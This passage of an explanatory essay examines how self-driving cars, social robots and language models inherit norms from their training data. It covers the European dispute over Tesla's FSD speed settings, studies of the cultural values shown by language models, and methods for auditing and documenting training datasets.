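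This is good evidence that the cars did not overtake everyone around them, but the study compared their speed with that of other drivers, not with the posted limit. Suppose a car detects a limit of 50 and travels at 64 among vehicles doing 65. Everyone is driving legally if the car has misread a 70 sign, but speeding if the limit really is 50. The study counts both cases as successes. This assumes that other drivers' speed is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. The sampling rules also excluded empty roads, where the car would have had no other drivers to match.

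### Approval and the dispute over safety figures

The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted FSD provisional approval on 10 April 2026, which other EU countries could then recognise. The RDW wrote that it had tested the system for more than a year and a half and that the driver remains responsible. It also warned that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable.

That warning matters because much of Tesla's safety evidence came from North America. Tesla reported that cars using FSD there had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But owners choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledged that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla also compared FSD in North America with manual driving in Europe, so differences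 between the continents could have affected the result.

In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, its self-published safety statistics. Independent researchers called the statistics misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. Norway's road authority similarly complained that the figures in Tesla's safety report were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official accident statistics, according to newmobility.news.

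The regulator, the RDW, replied in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It said it had compared FSD test vehicles driven in Europe with recent European Teslas without FSD, checked how Tesla collected the data, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". The RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually.

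This answers the objection about American data better than it answers the objection about who produced the data, since Tesla still supplied much of it. The absence of collisions in Tesla's European tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. FSD drove about a million miles there without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system, but Tesla's operators drove nearly twice as far by hand and had none either. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

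Both sides argued about collision rates, which are the wrong measure of inherited norms because they don't capture habits that other drivers accommodate, such as rolling through stop signs or following too closely.

### Where a speeding car gets its speed

A Tesla can exceed the speed limit for at least four reasons. It may imitate the drivers in its training recordings. It may misread the limit or rely on an outdated map. In Europe, Tesla also offered two settings that can lead to speeding. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the limit (Reuters report on Swedish objections, in Claims Journal, 2026).

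A driver who sets an offset of 50 percent lets the car drive at up to 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and that choice doesn't depend on the training data. Traficom notes that the car won't always drive at the higher speed, because it still adapts to the situation, but that the setting makes deliberate speeding possible. Contextual Max Speed takes its norm from nearby drivers. In principle, this solves the problem of a car driving by foreign norms, since a Tesla in Helsinki would match Finnish traffic. But the car would also copy local speeding, which Traficom says is very common in Finland.

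Of the four causes, only imitation passes on the habits of the people in the training recordings, and it is the hardest to observe. A Belgian test in July 2026 came close to isolating it. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Model 3 for about 400 kilometres over three days. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* reports that the testers set the offset to zero and switched off the contextual setting, so neither option can explain how the car drove.

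The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 Brussels road segments with a limit of 30 kilometres an hour. Its top speed on those 16 averaged 44. It also exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 residential zones with a limit of 20. On about 90 percent of the tested segments, the screen showed too high a limit, sometimes after briefly displaying the correct sign.

The wrong speed limit can't fully explain how the car drove, though it is the simplest explanation for the speeding. If the car registered the limit as 50 and stayed below it, the speeding would reflect a missing skill. But if the 90 percent figure holds for the 29 Brussels segments, the car displayed too high a limit on about 26 of them and sped on only 16, so it kept to 30 on at least ten segments while displaying a higher number. Something else held it back there, perhaps parked cars, a narrow street, slow traffic or a learned sense of how people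 drive on such streets. The same learned sense could have led it to drive faster on wider streets. To test this, someone would have to correct the displayed limit and drive the same streets again.

An Australian trial also points to trouble with reading speed limits. During 100 days on the road, the drivers intervened more than 90 percent of the time at speed limits that applied only at certain times, such as those in school zones, according to the University of Queensland (2026). Once, the car slowed to the school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours.

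The Belgian car's behaviour around cyclists more likely reflects an inherited norm. It repeatedly tried to pass cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake them. On most other streets, drivers may pass a cyclist when there is plenty of room, so recordings from those streets would teach a car to overtake without showing it the exception for cycle streets. The car may instead have failed to recognise the cycle-street sign. The testers found it generally courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it often yielded to them before it had to.

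The RDW said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, called it "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". Adapting over time would help with misread signs, but recordings of drivers who routinely do 44 in a 30 zone would teach the car to keep speeding. Holding the driver responsible is also a weaker safeguard if the screen shows the wrong limit. The test involved one car and one software version on selected roads, so it can't establish how often Teslas make these errors.

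### The November changes and the coming vote

The political argument focused on the settings. In September the European Transport Safety Council, an independent road-safety organisation, asked the EU to reject two of FSD's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Germany's transport ministry took a softer position in October, accepting speeds up to 10 percent above the limit on the grounds that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*).

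On 3 November the RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum offset above the speed limit from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, the highest speed a driver can allow therefore fell from 75 to 55 km/h. The offset also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and other speed functions are off by default (凤凰网, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). The system's European name became Tesla Assisted Driving.

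| Reason for exceeding the limit | Source of the speed | Effect of the new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed Offset | the driver's choice | at most 10% above the limit, zero at each start |
| Contextual Max Speed | nearby traffic | off by default |
| Wrong limit | signs or map data | none |
| Imitation | drivers in the training recordings | none |

The changes therefore restrict the two causes that were menu settings. Regulators could name those settings, argue about a number and check that Tesla had changed it. The changes don't address the causes that remained in the Belgian test, where the offset was already zero.

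EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the population, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France, previously among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Before the meeting, the European Commission confirmed that Tesla still had to make further safety-related changes, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

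If the Commission authorises the exemption, Traficom expects the EU to spend about two years adapting its rules, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. Many cars might then choose their speed by matching the surrounding traffic. The Teslas that could run the system now make up about 0.24 percent of Finland's passenger cars, so almost all the cars around them are driven by people. If cars with this technology became common, they would increasingly match one another's speed.

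### Giving a language model a values survey

Researchers compare language models' answers with people's, because the models have no equivalent of a speed limit to break. The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries questions such as how important God is in their lives and whether they think most people can be trusted. Researchers give a model the same questions and answer options, either ask each question many times or read off the probability of each answer, and look for the countries whose people answer most similarly.

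In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people from 65 countries. GPT's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The less a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's. The correlation was −0.70, which means that cultural distance from the United States accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how closely their people's answers resembled GPT's.

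Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They used ten survey questions that place a population on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. If a model's position is (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ) and a country's is (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ), the cultural distance between them is

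$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_k)^2 + (y_m - y_k)^2}$$

All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person from a particular country. For the three newest models, this brought their answers closer to those of people in that country for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories, and did not help for the rest. So the models had often learned something about how people elsewhere would answer, but did not answer that way by default.

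The models may have learned their values largely from American and Northern European text, but the similarity between their answers and those of people in these countries doesn't show where the text came from. People who publish online are not a random sample of their compatriots, and quality filters favour some of them over others. A secular, self-expressive answer could come from a minority of writers in many countries as easily as from a majority in Denmark.

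A model can also match a population's average without reproducing the variety of its views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked several models questions from American opinion polls. One model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, although the Americans polled disagreed. Such a chatbot may never express a view that a third of a country holds, just as a self-driving car may never make a full stop if most drivers don't.

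### Models from different countries

A multiple-choice question may force a model to take a position it would not otherwise express. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a more natural task, asking 17 models to describe more than 4,000 political figures with prompts that did not mention values. Each model then rated how positively its own description presented the person. Because the researchers used the same names throughout, they could compare models from different companies and the same model in English and Chinese.

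Both the developer and the prompt language affected which figures the models favoured. In English, Western models were more favourable than non-Western models towards figures associated with liberal democratic values. Models tended to be more favourable towards figures aligned with the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese than in English. The difference between developers could come from the pretraining corpus, post-training or deliberate restrictions, since companies in different countries differ in all three. The difference between languages within one model is easier to interpret because the company and the network are the same, so the prompt language must be bringing out different things that the model learned.

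Lu, Song and Zhang found a similar language effect on less political matters in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025). They tested GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and both gave more weight to context and to people's ties to others in Chinese than in English. Since an American and a Chinese model changed in the same direction, the developer's nationality can't explain the shift. The most likely explanation is that people writing in Chinese and in English demonstrate somewhat different habits, and that the models learned to associate each set of habits with its language.

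### State media in the training text

Differences between a model's answers in different languages don't show which texts caused them. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to connect models' answers to a particular source. They found large amounts of material from China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that directs the country's news media, in open Chinese-language training datasets. The training data of commercial models isn't public, so the researchers tested what those models had memorised. The models completed distinctive phrases from the propaganda much more often than phrases from other documents.

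A model can memorise a phrase without adopting its point of view, and favourable answers in Chinese might simply reflect what Chinese speakers think. The researchers therefore further trained an open-weight model on state media, after which it gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English, both to the researchers' own questions and to questions that real Chinese-speaking users had asked.

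This is stronger evidence than a survey alone, because an experiment supports the claim that training text affects a model's answers. The evidence is weaker on how large the effect is in commercial systems. Further training on one kind of text concentrates its influence, as the controlled studies of pretraining also did, whereas a commercial model is trained on that text mixed with everything else and then goes through post-training.

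State media also shows how a government can shape a demonstration environment without access to the company that trains the model. The government can multiply an article's presence on the web by having many outlets publish it. Deduplication would remove most of the extra copies, but a developer who treated duplicates as a sign of quality, as K2-V2's builders did, would amplify them. A government can also censor competing accounts before any crawler can collect them.

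### Tracing behaviour to its source

Language models' survey answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' answers to the political compass test changed with whether and how the prompt forced them to choose an option, how the researchers paraphrased the prompt, and whether the models could answer in their own words. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that changes in format also considerably altered the results of cultural surveys, and that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its closeness on others.

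These criticisms weaken precise claims, such as that a model's values are those of one named country, more than the broad finding that models resemble people in rich Western countries. Atari and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both reached that broad finding, using different sets of questions. The language effect is also fairly robust, because it appeared in descriptions of politicians, in psychological tests and in users' own questions. But most of the models in these studies are several generations old, and newer ones may have different defaults.

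Even a stable survey answer from a released model would not show whether pretraining or post-training produced it. Comparing the model with the version before post-training can help, if the developer has published one. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of models with only pretraining tended to resemble those of Americans with less education and lower incomes, while the opinions of models trained on human feedback moved towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. A survey of the finished model would therefore have given the wrong impression of the corpus, because the people whose judgements guided post-training, or the instructions they followed, had also acted as demonstrators of a kind.

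The same problem is harder to investigate in cars. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times in two languages, but can't repeat a near-miss on a Brussels street under the same conditions. Incident reports rarely identify the cause in training, because investigators only need to establish what the car did and who was responsible. However, traffic law provides a standard that doesn't depend on the demonstrators, so a rolling stop can be recognized as a departure from it. No written code settles how a language model should describe a politician, and people who share the model's habits may not notice them.

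## Ways to find the norms a dataset has passed on

Developers can investigate an agent's habits more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they have the training data and can repeat the training. They can count the relevant situations in the data, test the finished agent, retrain it without part of the data, or trace its behaviour to particular examples. Counting requires no training, while retraining can take many times as much computation as building the agent.

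### Counting the situations in which norms matter

An auditor starts by listing situations in which people expect something of one another, such as meeting head-on in a corridor, reaching a door at the same moment or arriving at an empty junction with a stop sign. The auditor then tags each instance in the recordings, much as the ACME recordings are tagged by scenario, and counts the tags by place and demonstrator. The tags should include what the other people did, because even a thousand head-on encounters reveal little about the operator's rule without a record of which side the other person took.

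The main drawback of reviewing encounters by hand is the labour. At a minute each, a thousand encounters take about 17 hours. Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so auditors of text depend on classifiers, which also make mistakes, as the dialect classifier used on C4 did.

A dataset can have many demonstrators and still depend on one. If demonstrator *j* supplies a share *pⱼ* of the examples of some situation, the effective number of demonstrators is

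$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Ten operators who contribute equally give *N* = 10. If one of them supplies 90 percent and the others split the rest, *N* is about 1.2.

Counts reveal missing situations, one-sided samples and dependence on a few people before anyone trains an agent. They can't show what an agent learned from the data, and they omit any situation the auditor didn't think to list.

### Tests built from conflict cases

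In a behavioural test, the auditor writes down two rules that both fit the recordings, then stages situations where the rules call for different actions. The auditor also tests the agent in ordinary scenes as a control, because an agent that fails those too may lack the skill. A language model can answer thousands of test prompts quickly. With a robot, 200 trials of two minutes each take nearly seven hours and require people to walk towards it.

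The test scenes must not let an agent follow a norm by luck. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a simulated world where a newcomer enters a café, library or other public place that has a hidden norm. The 50 norms, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training text. In the test scenes, the most direct route to the goal always breaks the norm. For instance, if the bottom door is forbidden, the newcomer has to take a seat near it before leaving. A planner that ignored the norms completed every task but broke the norm every time.

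NormGym gives language models 200 steps to work out a norm by watching other agents and acting among them. A red cross marks any agent that has just broken the norm. The models then face new scenes. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3 percent of the test episodes set in the place where it had learned. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it.

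Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits would mislead a model. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every step, that never drew a sanction. The model still succeeded every time on six norms but did worse on the other two, both of which put a door off limits. In one case, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. An agent trained purely by imitation is in a weaker position, because its recordings usually don't mark which behaviors are norms and which are coincidences.

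A conflict test shows which of the two rules better describes the agent's behaviour in the staged scenes. It doesn't show which recordings produced that behaviour, and the agent may be following a third rule that matches one of the two there.

### Retraining without one source

The developer can test whether a particular source, such as a city, an operator or a website, taught the habit by removing its demonstrations, retraining with the same settings and giving both agents the same conflict test. Repeating each training run from several starting values shows how much of the difference between the agents is due to chance.

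Like the controlled experiments on language models, this gives direct evidence of cause, but it takes a lot of compute. Ten sources with three runs each require thirty training runs, plus a few on all the data for comparison. That may be feasible for a small robot network, but not for a leading language model. Even a research project on grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its results by retraining, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

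Removing one source at a time can also miss a norm that several sources share. If recordings from Texas and Michigan both teach a robot to keep right, it will still keep right after the builder removes either one. The builder would have to remove both to find the norm, and with ten sources there are 45 pairs to test and more than a thousand combinations of all sizes.

A model can also learn the same thing from related material. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Models trained on the remaining text still learned the construction from similar ones. Likewise, a model trained without any etiquette manuals might still pick up manners from novels.

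### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution estimates the effect of removing each training example without actually retraining. Its best-known tool is the influence function. Let *z* be a training example, ℓ the training loss, θ the trained parameters and *f* some measure of the agent's behaviour, such as the probability of going right in a particular test encounter. The influence of *z* on *f* is

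$$\Psi(z, f) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$$

The last factor describes how the example pulls on the parameters. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into how far the parameters would move, given how all the other examples constrain them. The first factor converts this movement into a change in behaviour. With *n* training examples, removing *z* changes *f* by about −Ψ/*n*.

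A simple example is a robot with a single parameter, the distance it steps aside, which it learned as the average of 100 recordings. The average is 0.40 metres to the right, but in one recording the operator stepped 0.60 metres to the left. With half the squared error as the loss, *H* is 1 and the influence of that recording on the distance is −0.60 − 0.40 = −1.00. By the formula, removing the recording would move the average 0.0100 metres further right. Recalculating the average gives a shift of 0.0101 metres.

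The estimate is much less dependable for large neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations, the crudest of which leaves *H* out. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the usual fixes also change what the formula measures, and that the effect it is supposed to predict is very sensitive to the randomness of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually reweighting or filtering the data.

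#### Robot demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, adapted the method to robots, whose success depends on a long series of actions. They trained a robot arm by behaviour cloning, ran it 25 times and gave each run a score *Rᵢ* of 1 for success or −1 for failure. (In simulation they used 100 runs.) They then scored each demonstration *d* by its influence on the actions in those *m* runs:

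$$\text{score}(d) \propto \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \sum_{(s',a') \in \text{run } i}\;\sum_{(s,a) \in d} \Psi\big((s,a),\, \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big)$$

A demonstration gets a high score if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and the actions in failed runs less likely. The builder discards the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains.

In one test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. People slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and picked it up in the rest, and the trained arm always slid it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the arm failed every time. After retraining on the demonstrations CUPID selected, it succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of runs. With methods that favoured consistent demonstrations, the arm kept its sliding habit, because people varied more when picking the bin up.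 Filtering demonstrations by a quality score can therefore remove the ones the agent needs in a new place.

CUPID's full score depends on how someone defines success. To trace a passing habit to its source, an auditor could score every pass on the blocked side as a failure, or leave out *Rᵢ* and examine which demonstrations made the robot go right at all. The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy. It also ranks demonstrations individually, so it can miss a habit that many of them produce together.

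#### Text that influences and text that matches

In a text dataset, an auditor has to distinguish passages that express an idea from passages that made the model express it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) compared the two for an 8-billion-parameter model and its 160-billion-token corpus. Conventional keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while the paper's influence method was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the model's answer after one more training step on them. Some of these passages contained only common names or facts of a similar kind. The two sets of passages became more alike as the models grew.

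Sindlinger and colleagues checked three influence methods by retraining small models without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical feature or fact. The passages the methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but didn't always contain that feature or fact. The same could happen with norms, so the text that most affects a model's advice about social visits may not mention visits at all.

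Researchers have begun to use attribution to study values. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates influence language models' predictions, and that concrete statements about companies' commitments had more influence in total than scorecards rating them. But attribution methods can disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports a claim they already want to make. An auditor can guard against this by naming the methods before seeing any results.

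*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. It was built for the open OLMo models, whose training data totals 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in that data and keeps those with the least common words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. Because the index holds the whole corpus in sorted order, a search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

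Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's answer did not necessarily cause it. If ten thousand pages contain a polite formula, the model would have learned it without the ten that OLMoTrace displays. A model can also absorb a norm without copying a sentence, for example from thousands of stories in which servants speak last. Even small changes of wording can hide a source. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables, the tool missed the longer passages because every new name interrupted the match. OLMoTrace can quickly find candidate sources, which the developer can then test by retraining a small model without them.

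### An audit of a corridor robot

Suppose a builder has trained a delivery robot to imitate recordings from an American hospital, where most people keep right, and wants to use it in a hospital where 90 percent keep left. All the figures are invented. Three operators recorded 1,000 head-on encounters, and the builder filtered out those with sudden braking. The builder starts the audit by counting.

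| Operator | Person kept right | Person kept left | Person kept left, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 506 | 44 | 10 |
| B | 294 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 12 |

The operators nearly always took the free side. But the only conflict cases are the 50 encounters with people on the left, and the filter removed 38 of these, compared with 19 of the other 950. Operator A supplied 44 of the 50, so the effective number of demonstrators for these encounters was about 1.3.

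Next comes the conflict test. The builder and the new hospital agree beforehand that the robot may take the blocked side in at most 5 percent of encounters with people on the left. Ten colleagues then walk towards it on their left, 20 times each. The robot takes the blocked side in 124 of the 200 trials, or 62 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} = 0.067$$

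which gives a range of 55 to 69 percent. This treats the trials as independent, although the robot may react in a particular way to one colleague's height or gait. If one person's trials have a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.05), or 1.4, to about 9 points. The robot fails by a wide margin either way. In 50 control trials with colleagues on the right it took the free side every time, so it can see people and steer around them. In the new hospital, it would block someone in about 56 of every 100 head-on encounters.

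The builder postpones the launch and retrains without the filter, and the failure rate falls to 31 percent. The difference of 31 points has a margin of about 9, so the filter was probably responsible for around half the failures. (A careful builder would repeat both training runs, since chance differences between runs add to that margin.)

Restoring the 38 encounters isn't enough, so operators B and C record 300 more in the original hospital, with colleagues walking on the left. They don't record in the new hospital, though it would be easier, because the network might then learn one side for each building. The builder retrains again and runs 200 new trials with different people in a third building. The robot takes the blocked side three times. For proportions this close to zero, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the formula above, and its upper limit here is 4.3 percent. With a fourth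 failure, it would have been just over 5 percent. The robot then goes to one ward for a trial period, during which staff count how often people have to step aside for it.

### Relearning after deployment

Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) argue in *From Learning to Relearning* that robots trained on human behaviour can copy discrimination along with good manners. They propose a second stage of training after deployment, in which the robot logs its speed, its distance from people, its collisions and the rules it broke. Software clusters similar episodes and measures how strongly each cluster is related to a protected characteristic such as age, gender, race or disability. If the relationship exceeds a chosen threshold, the software raises an alarm or subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward, and the robot learns a new policy.

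Hurtado and colleagues give hypothetical cases. In one, a cleaning robot in a shopping mall has learned from recordings that contain nobody with impaired mobility, so it keeps mispredicting where slow walkers will go. Those errors would form a cluster that matches a group of people. Linking the cluster to that group would require data on who belongs to which group, which Hurtado and colleagues admit is rarely available. They suggest that an unusual cluster could still prompt a person to investigate. Comparing groups would also fail to detect a robot that keeps right among people who keep left, since it gets in everyone's way equally.

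*Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) implements parts of this idea by teaching a robot a passing side after its original training. The robot used a diffusion planner, which can produce different paths around the same people from different starting noise. The researchers froze the planner and trained a second network to choose the noise, penalizing it whenever the robot was on the wrong side of pedestrians. The robot selects among movements the planner can already produce, which makes dangerous experiments less likely. A physical robot learned to keep left, or to keep right, within 500 attempts and remained about as good at reaching its goal. But the five pedestrians around it were virtual, and the researchers had to specify the rule. An operator who already knows which side people keep to locally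 could set it directly with a control like the one Schaible and colleagues built.

*Mind the Context* (Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a network can learn new norms without forgetting old ones. The network rates how appropriate nine actions, such as vacuuming or starting a conversation, would be in a picture of a room. It learned six indoor settings one after another while rehearsing a small store of earlier examples. Its typical error was 0.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 when it learned all six at once. The rooms were synthetic, and the network rates actions but does not carry them out.

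Neither system works out a local norm from the reactions of the people around it. NormGym suggests that this is hard even for strong language models, whose beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay away from members of other groups. No such rule existed, and the model saw others break it 173 times without a sanction, but it gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. A hospital robot that learned this way would have to annoy people first, and they might step aside without complaining. The review *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes continual adaptation from human feedback as a direction for future systems.

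### Who chooses the norms to test

In the invented audit, the builder and the hospital chose the norm and the 5 percent limit. The patients and visitors who would meet the robot had no say. Hurtado and colleagues want underrepresented groups to take part in development. As an example of what happens otherwise, they describe a team that tested its navigation method for assistive robots only on men. The team cited research on gender differences in spatial problem-solving, but its tests couldn't show how well the robot worked around women.

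An auditor who asks several people and averages their answers can miss disagreements among them. Karpinski and colleagues defined the appropriate score for each action as the mean of about three ratings. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same mean as three ratings of 3, although in the first case one person finds the action very inappropriate. An audit could report such disagreements and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the place. The people who share the corridor should at least be able to propose tests, since they are the ones who have to move.

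Auditors can test only the norms they have already thought of, the objection goes, while the most deeply ingrained norms are the ones nobody notices. This is true of counts and conflict tests, which both start from a list. But auditors can also search for differences without naming them first. A builder with recordings from two places can train one policy on each, π_A and π_B, run both on the same large set of scenes and rank the scenes by how much the policies differ, using the divergence from NOMAD's penalty:

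$$D(s) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_B(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

People then look through the top hundred scenes. Some will reflect a different camera or a gap in one of the datasets, but others may show a custom that nobody had listed. Clustering a robot's log, as Hurtado and colleagues propose, can also reveal unexpected patterns. An auditor can also start from a complaint and trace the behaviour back through the data.

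These searches can find a norm only if the sensors recorded it and it varies between places or groups. For example, comparing ACME's sites would not reveal that its remote operators had no stock phrase for letting someone else go first, because the phrase was missing at every site. A visitor might notice the omission if they wondered why the robot never said "After you".

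## Records and laws on where training data comes from

An auditor can count encounters by place and operator only if the people who made the recordings noted both. Researchers have designed standard forms for such notes since 2018, and lawmakers in the European Union and California now require developers to disclose some of this information.

### What the forms ask

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for language datasets in 2018. Its author names the variety of the language (Nigerian English, say, rather than just English) and describes the speakers or writers by age, gender, native language and similar traits. The author also explains when and where people produced the text, whom they were addressing, and why the curator chose it. A data statement comes close to describing a demonstration environment because it records who produced the text, for whom, and in what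 setting.

Datasheets cover any kind of data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The form has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Several are relevant to norms, including who collected the data, over what period, whether a sample represents the larger set it came from, and whether anyone removed records during cleaning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also lists questions for data about people, including whether the dataset identifies groups by gender or race and whether the information came from the people themselves.

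For a robot dataset, those questions about people mostly concern the passers-by in the video. A builder asked who collected the data could answer "graduate students" without mentioning how those students steer around other people.

Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced data cards in 2022 as structured summaries, with questions ranging from broad to detailed so that both managers and engineers can find what they need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as documentation for teams. Google's template has separate headings for data inclusion and exclusion criteria and for the instructions given to annotators. Annotators, however, label recordings of behaviour that demonstrators have already produced. None of the three forms has a question specifically about what instructions a robot's operator received or which local customs the operator followed,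 although a conscientious author could include both under a general heading.

### How fully people complete them

Many dataset authors leave documentation forms largely blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. The site supplies the headings for every card, but ten of the nineteen subsections were each empty in at least 57 percent of the cards. Only 18 percent had content in the subsection on who the source data came from, which is probably the most important one for tracing norms.

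Popular datasets have more complete records. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards from the same site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0 percent had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets that nobody had downloaded. A typical user therefore sees a fuller record than the average card would suggest. But these figures only measure whether sections were filled in, and an author can fill in a section without answering the question an auditor would ask.

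Companies that build large general-purpose models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored such companies out of 100 and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index had added indicators and companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that any one company disclosed less.

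Models that anyone can download may still lack adequate records of their training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for an account of this data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with that account.

### A record for the Austin recordings

A careful paper describes SCAND, a dataset of robots steered around the University of Texas campus. The table records the dataset's demonstration environment using only information from that paper.

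| Item | Stated in the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Sidewalks, roads, lawns and buildings on one campus | Time spent in each |
| Period | Peak hours, including two football game days | Calendar dates |
| Demonstrators | Four people, two of them authors of the paper | Drives per person, where each person grew up |
| Robots | Four-legged Spot, up to 1.6 m/s; wheeled Jackal, up to 2.0 m/s | Hours per robot |
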